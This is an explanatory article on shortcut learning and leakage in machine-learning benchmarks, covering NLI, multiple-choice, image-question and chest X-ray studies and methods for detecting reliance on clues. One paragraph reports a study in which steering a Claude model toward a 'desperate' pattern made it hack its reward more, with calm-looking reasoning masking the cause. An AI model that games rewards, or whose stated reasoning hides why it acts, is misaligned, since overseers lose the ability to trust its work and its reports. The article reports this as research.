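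On another dataset, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences. Its hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because the network is using a real-world regularity. Even so, the dataset doesn't test inference from a premise.

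The problem remains when language models replace crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also score well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing patterns.

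### Does the full system use the clue?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that success on partial input shows that a clue exists, but doesn't show that models given the full input use it. A system that reads both sentences might get the same examples right by comparing them.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading systems of the time, trained on full pairs, scored 92% to 93% on the easy examples and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on the clues. That would explain the gap, but the easy examples may also involve simpler inferences. The systems must also have used something besides the classifier's rules, because a system that only copied those rules would have got every hard example wrong.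 To find out how much a trained model depends on a clue, researchers have to change the clue and see whether the model's answers change.

A low score is no guarantee that a dataset is clean either, because some clues need the whole input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair of words determined the label:

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
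|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so the code word in one sentence doesn't help predict the label by itself. A system that sees both code words can look up the answer in the table and score 100% while ignoring the rest of the text.

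Feng and colleagues then found a natural case in SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise, solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". The nearest training examples described children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying. A hypothesis-only test cannot find a clue like this, since "crying" alone doesn't determine the label.

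### Multiple choice without the question

Researchers now run the same test on multiple-choice benchmarks by showing a model the answer options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

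| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong answers. The model's lead over random guessing grew from 14 points to 31, even though adding options should have made guessing harder. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make the problem worse. On a version of MMLU for which a language model wrote every question and option, the score was 61%.

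A filter can also miss clues that a model could learn. Models had scored up to 70% on the HellaSwag benchmark when prompted without the question. Models prompted this way did worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the answer options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Larger models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, without any such training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options, but not the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering raised the score in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

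Some of the models' strategies were plainly shortcuts. In one ARC question, the model must choose which of four objects could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

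Other strategies used the knowledge that the question was meant to test. The models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to reconstruct the question and then answer it. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the real question in meaning in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of the cases it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question is not always a flaw. Their evidence is the models' written reasoning, which passed three reliability checks but may not describe how the models actually chose their answers. They also couldn't rule out that the questions were in the models' training data.

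*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and had twelve language models answer in their own words. Accuracy fell by 31.3 percentage points compared with multiple choice, with drops of about 24 to 40 points for individual models. Lucky guesses cannot explain the whole drop, because with four options they would add only 25 points for a model that could answer none of the questions and 12.5 for one that could answer half. The options must also have helped models recognise or work out answers that they could not produce unaided, although open answers also give a grader more to reject. A doctor with a patient has no list of options, so the lower score is more relevant for predicting how models would perform in clinical use.

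### Image questions without the image

Many image-understanding benchmarks also contain questions that models can answer without the visual evidence. According to *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which covers university subjects. On the Vietnamese benchmark *VMMU* (2025), commercial models averaged 51.5% without the visual evidence, about twice the 25.9% expected from guessing.

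A model might answer correctly because it knows the answer from elsewhere, as when a question asks how tall a refrigerator is. Or the benchmark's answers might be skewed in a way that a model can learn. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split the text of a test set into five parts, trained a language model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated the parts until they had scored every question. Any gain over the same model without this training comes from patterns in the test set.

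| Benchmark | Text only, before training | Text only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (layout of filmed rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (positions of objects in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The patterns were easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42. The training did not improve results on MMMU, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, so correct answers there seem to come mostly from knowledge.

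Learning the patterns in a test's questions can look like progress. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 extra questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the videos and by 18.8 points when it was tested without them, so the training may have taught it little about spatial reasoning.

How well a model does without the images also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models, which often described pictures that did not exist and answered from those descriptions. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks where this was tried. Benchmark designers commonly use such a prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they would miss some.

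On average, the four models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio makes no allowance for chance. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a coin toss would "keep" 62.5% of the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time. The raw scores are more informative, and the researchers' counts for three benchmarks allow a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 with images | GPT-5.1 without | Gemini 3 Pro with images | Gemini 3 Pro without |
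|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 32.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.1 with the images and lower without them, so its lead in using the images is larger than its lead in ordinary scores.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only about a quarter of each benchmark. The share removed overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with five options, if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would answer correctly on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions.

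Benchmarks can avoid giving the answer away. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six openly available models scored between 1% and 9% without the image. A score that stays the same without images can mean that the dataset contains a clue, but it can also mean that the model can't do the task. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models scored 0% on one task both with and without images. On a five-option task in the same study, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any image.

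### X-rays that identify the hospital

In medical images, the clue and the disease are in the same picture, so it is harder to remove the clue and keep the disease. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem with a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital. Pneumonia was visible in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

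The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The hospital rule had an AUC of 0.861. For a rule with only two possible outputs, the AUC is the average of its accuracy on images with pneumonia and its accuracy on images without it. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH, which gives roughly 0.86.

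A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. It also scored lower when tested on each hospital's images separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. When all the images come from one hospital, recognising the hospital does not help to rank them.

To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

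| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the two hospitals it was trained on. Its Indiana scores were lower with all four unbalanced training sets than with balanced data, though each Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Repeated patients cannot explain the high scores at the two training hospitals, since the researchers never put one patient's images from those hospitals in both the training and test data.

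Covering the metal token would not have fixed this, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Using images from a single hospital would have left a similar problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable scans in its test set into inpatient wards and the emergency department, which used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could have used the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

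Early in the pandemic, developers often made the problem worse by taking their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their comparison images from another. If the sources don't overlap, a rule that recognises the source has an AUC of 1. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. Consistent with this, they found that predictive performance halved on X-rays from another dataset.

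They also warn that good results on outside data do not prove that a system relies on signs of the disease, because the new hospital's images may contain the same clue. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. A network that detects tubes could pass a test at any hospital that treats patients this way, but miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

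Asadi and colleagues recently trained a language model on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The model has three billion parameters and cannot process images, so they trained it on only the text of the benchmark's public training questions. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The underlying model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training.

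The comparison was uneven because the small model was trained on more than half a million questions in the same style, while the radiologists had no such practice. The leading models may have read the X-rays properly and still scored lower than the small model. But a company that trained its product on the same public questions could report a better score than a radiologist's even if its software ignored the X-rays.

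## How can one tell which features a model relies on?

Once a partial-input test has revealed a clue, researchers can find out whether a model uses it by breaking the link between the clue and the label and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. They can do this by building a whole test set or by editing examples one at a time. They can also look inside the model, or change something there and see how its answers change.

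### Tests that break the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from three shortcuts that a system trained on MultiNLI might use to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. For each one, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They called the resulting test HANS. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, did as follows:

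| The shortcut answers "entailment" if the hypothesis | Example where that is wrong | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

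The six separate scores show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as a system using the shortcuts would. Their average of about 55% obscures this, because it looks like guessing on a test with only two possible answers, as HANS has.

The training data favoured these shortcuts. Among MultiNLI's training pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 supported the first shortcut and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" paired with "I care". A network could handle these by keeping the first shortcut and learning a second one about negation.

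A low score on a new test might only mean that the new test is harder. HANS does seem harder for crowd workers, who averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did about equally well where the right answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain why nearly all of BERT's errors went in one direction.

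McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all six categories, so the network was capable of learning the distinctions. The added data could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers withheld training pairs in which a passive sentence entailed the hypothesis but kept pairs in which it did not. BERT then scored 0% on the withheld kind, probably because it had learned that passive sentences never entail the hypothesis.

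*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) describes a way to disable many shortcuts at once. Each example in the task gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. One warrant connects the reason to the claim, and the other connects it to the opposite claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system has to pick "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" over "All other search engines redirect to Google".

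The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, only three points below the average for untrained people. But the wording of the warrants often indicated the correct answer. In 64% of the examples, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two warrants, and in 61% of those examples, that warrant was correct. BERT scored up to 71% when given only the warrants.

Niven and Kao added a copy of every argument with the claim negated, which made the other warrant correct. A system that looks only at the warrants picks the same one both times, so it is right exactly once and scores 50%, whichever words it uses as clues. After training on the original data, BERT averaged 50% on this rebalanced test and never exceeded 53%.

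Niven and Kao also argue that clues in the reason and the claim account for the last six points of BERT's 77%. This is less convincing, because it relies on comparing the best runs. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% with the warrants alone to 60.0% with the reason added and 53.2% with the claim added instead. The rebalanced test is much better evidence, but the model was trained on only 1,210 arguments, so the test does not establish what BERT could have learned from better data. Negating the claims also did not remove every clue. Models trained on the negated examples did better than chance, which they attribute to patterns that combine the claim with the warrant.

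### Changing one detail

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend making small edits to existing test questions. They had experts change a few words, or swap a picture, so that the right answer usually changed but most of the surface clues stayed. A question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right.

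Suppose a test has 100 film reviews, and an expert edits each one so that a positive review becomes negative or the reverse. A model labels both versions correctly for 40 of the reviews. For the other 60, it relies on a clue that the edit left in place, such as the name of a popular director, so it gives the same answer to both versions.

| How the model answers | Pairs | Originals right | Edited versions right | Both right |
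|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the review | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Follows a clue that fits the original | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a clue that fits the edited version | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The model scores 90% on the original test and 70% on all 200 reviews, but it gets both reviews right in only 40 of the 100 pairs. That number cannot be calculated from accuracy on single reviews, because another model with 140 correct answers might get both reviews right in 70 pairs and both wrong in 30.

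Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets. On four of them, they also tested themselves, making sure that nobody answered questions they had edited. Scores are percentages:

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
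| Quoref (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

If the edits had only made the questions harder or introduced mistakes, people should have done much worse too, but on the film reviews their scores fell by 0.4 points while the model's fell by 9.6. The evidence is weaker for Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or faulty questions may explain a good part of the model's drop.

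Low consistency also needs careful interpretation, because a model must get every version of an example right for it to count. If errors on the original and edited film reviews were unrelated, the model would get both right in about 79% of pairs (0.938 × 0.842), close to the 77.8% that Gardner and colleagues found. A program that analyses sentence structure did much worse than this calculation predicts. It had to work out, for instance, that "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If those errors were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly chose based on the words before the prepositional phrase and ignored the phrase itself.

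Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take one person about a week. The researchers advise against checking a model's answers while editing, because the edits would then target that model's weaknesses. They also warn that although contrast sets can expose a model's errors, passing them doesn't prove the model right, since nobody can write every relevant variation.

An edit can also remove a suspected clue without changing the right answer, which gives a counterfactual pair. A model that doesn't use the clue should answer both versions alike. In MultiNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but that doesn't establish that BERT uses the word. To test such patterns, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) made counterfactual pairs automatically. For each pattern, one language model rewrote examples to remove it, a program checked that it was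 gone, and a second language model checked that the relationship between the sentences had not changed. The researchers then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, relied on only six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. An analysis of the dataset alone could not have found this difference. In reviews labelled positive or negative, the method found patterns but no sign that the classifiers used them. When an example contained several suspected patterns, the rewriting usually removed them together, so the measured effect of one pattern may partly be due to another.

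Current models can also fail after a small edit, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when a gas stove replaced the car engine in a question about exothermic reactions, though one question is little evidence of how often this happens. Larger changes to a familiar test, such as removing the answer options, are difficult to interpret because they can also make the task harder. A model may also remember questions from well-known benchmarks, so its score can fall on an edited version even if the original contained no misleading clue.

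### Maps of what influenced an answer

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the model's output. These scores are easy to compute for the two-feature pneumonia network, which adds up its evidence. If the hospital's token points to pneumonia and the lungs do not, the token contributes +2.94 and the lungs −2.20. The total is about 0.75, which the network converts into a 68% probability of pneumonia. In a deep network, features interact over many layers, and the output can be divided among them in many ways. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The pixel scores then add up to the output.

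*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to two systems that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC, a popular dataset of nearly 10,000 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the maps for an older kind of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source, which nobody had noticed.

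Editing the images confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the maps had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Studying maps one at a time is slow and can miss things, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps by computer. For the older classifier, this revealed four ways it recognised a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and two on the tag, which was in a different place in upright and wide photographs. The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked its maps by eye. The network needed square pictures, so software had padded the edges of any that weren't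 square. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) similarly averages saliency scores within labelled regions of each image and collects the averages in a table for the whole dataset. This revealed some reliance on shortcuts that hardly affected accuracy and so could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary test score.

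However, maps can fail even when a shortcut is known to be there. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave photographs of birds random labels, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every picture that had one particular label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, which they could do only by using the alteration. A correct map should therefore put almost all of its score in the altered region.

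None of the five mapping methods did so reliably. The best put an average of 69% of its score there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map, since the region covered 40% of the image. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that its absence had led to the answer. A similar experiment with text tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word. The network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by checking whether a review used "a" or "the". These words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

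Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in X-ray and dog photograph datasets. Saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers knew what to look for and chose pictures that contained them, but were unreliable for the blur. The maps also highlighted tags that the model did not use.

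The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a shortcut that nobody had warned them about, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4, and people who also saw attribution maps gave it a median of 3. The maps may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. When people were warned about the shortcut, the median with maps was still 3. It was 2 among people who used a different method, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept chosen in advance.

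*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Success probably depends on the method and the kind of clue, so Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise training a model that has to use a known clue, and checking that the chosen method finds it before trusting the method on the real model.

Reading a map also requires a person to recognise what it highlights. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even when people can't see the signs, so a map could highlight the right pixels without a radiologist recognising what they show. They instead compare scores for image regions statistically across models and look for regions linked to the sensitive attribute.

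### Changing features inside the model

Researchers can also leave the input alone and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Setting some activations to zero is called ablation, and pushing them in a chosen direction is called steering. If the model's answers change, the altered activations can affect them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that these interventions provide stronger evidence than looking at attention weights does, because earlier studies had changed those weights drastically without changing the model's predictions.

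Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies activation patterns in a Claude model that correspond to emotions. According to The Decoder, steering the model by strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it hack its reward more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it do so less often. Sometimes when the model cheated under "desperate" steering, its written reasoning looked calm and methodical, so a person who read only that reasoning would have missed the cause.

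*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) reports an experiment on chest X-rays that is harder to interpret. The network had 144 attention heads, components that each set how much weight to give different patches of an image. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one head focused on the corner where hospitals stamp text and gave little weight to the lungs. Covering the text with a grey patch was a poor test because the head focused on the patch too. When the researchers instead filled the corner with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the rest.

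They then removed the head from a version of the network trained to diagnose chest diseases. If the diagnoses depended on text that this head picked up, they should have changed more often in the 123 images than in the others. Instead, the diagnoses changed in 4.9% of the 123 images and 5.2% of the others. Removing two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. But the results would look the same if the network attended to the text without using it for the diagnosis. The head already favoured the corner before the network had trained on any X-rays, so this preference did not come from a link between the text and disease. When the researchers filled in the corner, they measured the effect on attention but not on diagnoses, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network relies on the text either.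 Comparing diagnoses with and without the text would be a more direct test.

An ablation needs a control, since removing any part of a network may damage it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares removing features that seem to detect grammatical errors with removing the same number of random features. It also checks that the removal affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The X-ray study likewise compared effects on different kinds of input, which showed that the effect of removing the heads was not specific to the text.

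Researchers can also mislabel a model's internal features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They collected features that were more active when a model was reasoning, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model and data. Many supposed reasoning features may therefore respond to words that often accompany reasoning, just as a classifier can rely on a shortcut.

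Changing a feature can change a model's output even when that feature doesn't explain the model's ordinary behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. For input A the numbers are (2, 0, 1), and for input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. If a researcher changes B's second number to 1, the output becomes 1, as it is for A. But the original difference in outputs came from the third number, since the second was 0 for both inputs. Similarly, the steering experiment shows that the "desperate" pattern can increase cheating, but not how much of the model's ordinary cheating it causes.

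### When nobody has a guess

Most of these tests require researchers to guess in advance what a model might rely on. McCoy and colleagues chose three shortcuts to test before writing HANS, the experts who write contrast sets decide which details matter, and researchers running an ablation must choose which component to remove. Saliency maps require less advance knowledge, but people use them much better when they know what to look for.

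One precaution is to report accuracy for the group on which a model does worst, not just the average. For example, the land birds and water birds in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* can each appear against a land or water background, which makes four groups. Suppose 95% of the test pictures show a bird against its usual background. A classifier that uses only the background would score 95% overall but 0% on water birds over land.

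This check works only if somebody thinks of dividing the pictures by background. Dividing them in every possible way produces small groups, and a few will have low scores by chance. For example, if the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error for a group of 25 pictures is 8 percentage points. A low score in one small group should therefore be treated as a suspicion and tested on new examples.

Testing a model on data from a new site can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, because a different hospital, camera or group of writers changes many clues at once. If the score falls, the test does not show which clue was responsible, and the fall may have other causes, such as a different mix of patients. A model can also keep its score while still using a shortcut, since a clue such as a chest tube can be present at both sites.

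Computers can take over part of the search. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model batches of training examples without their labels and had it propose patterns that a classifier might use as shortcuts. The model wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so they could run it on every example. To guard against coincidences, they kept only patterns that were associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. Next, they looked at examples where a pattern was present but its associated label was wrong. If the classifier chose that label unusually often, they tested the pattern with counterfactual pairs.

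On MultiNLI, this procedure rediscovered the shortcuts based on shared words and negation without anyone specifying them. The researchers then used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrain part of the classifier, which raised its HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points. On a dataset of online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic ones, accuracy in the worst group with this method reached 70.1%, the same as when people labelled the groups by hand according to the demographic identities mentioned. However, measuring that accuracy still required the hand-made labels.

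The search covers only patterns that the language model proposes and can express in a line of code. That works well for a word such as "never", but it could miss a writer's style or a combination of clues that no short program captures.

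## How do the answers reach the system?

Sometimes the answer, or a near copy of it, reaches a system before or during the test, so the system doesn't need to guess from clues in the data. The answer can arrive through a faulty split between training and test data, a language model's training text, or the files and websites that an agent can open while it works.

### The same patient on both sides

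The engineers in the pneumonia example split their images at random, so if patients have more than one X-ray, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose each patient has five X-rays, and 80% of the images go into the training set. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other four images is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So the network has almost always trained on the same ribs and heart, usually with the same diagnosis. It could score well by recognising patients, which would not help it diagnose new ones.

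Scientists who use machine learning often make mistakes of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. One review in law found errors in 156 of 171 papers, and one in molecular biology found them in 42 of 59. The papers weren't a random sample, so these figures don't give the rate of leakage across science. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

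Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on its own training data |
| Joint pre-processing | They copy rare cases to balance the data before splitting it, so copies land on both sides |
| Joint feature selection | They pick the variables that predict best on all the data, including the test set |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
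| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Data from the future | A forecasting model trains on data from after the period it is tested on |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are on both sides |
| Sampling bias | The test of an autism detector leaves out borderline cases |

They use the word broadly. Under sampling bias, they even include the X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues, which did worse at new hospitals.

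The check is to split the data by whatever will be new to the system in use. If the hospital wants to diagnose new patients, all the images of one patient must go on the same side of the split. If it wants to sell the software to other hospitals, the training set must leave out some hospitals entirely. A forecasting system should train only on data from before a certain date. Researchers should fill in, balance or select data only after the split, using the training set alone. Rerunning an old study with a split like this gives a rough idea of how much of its score came from leakage.

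The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the system is claimed to do. The same patients can appear in both sets if the software will only ever monitor patients whose data it was trained on. Checking for overlap is harder when researchers don't know how their examples are related, as sometimes happens. For instance, proteins from the same family resemble each other, but a dataset may not list the families.

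### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also redid the analyses in one field, civil war prediction. Several political scientists had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted features as the two-feature pneumonia network did. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 reported better results for complex models, and only those four contained leakage.

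Three of the four errors involved imputation, filling in missing values, such as a country's income in some year, with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team imputed the training and test data together, so information could pass between them, and two others incorrectly reused an imputed dataset. The fourth team used variables that stood in for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

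Leakage had affected logistic regression too, but the complex models gained more from the leaked information because they can fit more patterns. An error that affects every model can therefore still make the wrong one look best.

All four papers had appeared in top-ten journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a sheet of 21 questions about how they separated their data and why each variable is legitimate. The sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four papers only if the researchers had answered correctly, and an outsider can't verify the answers without the code.

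### Searching the training data

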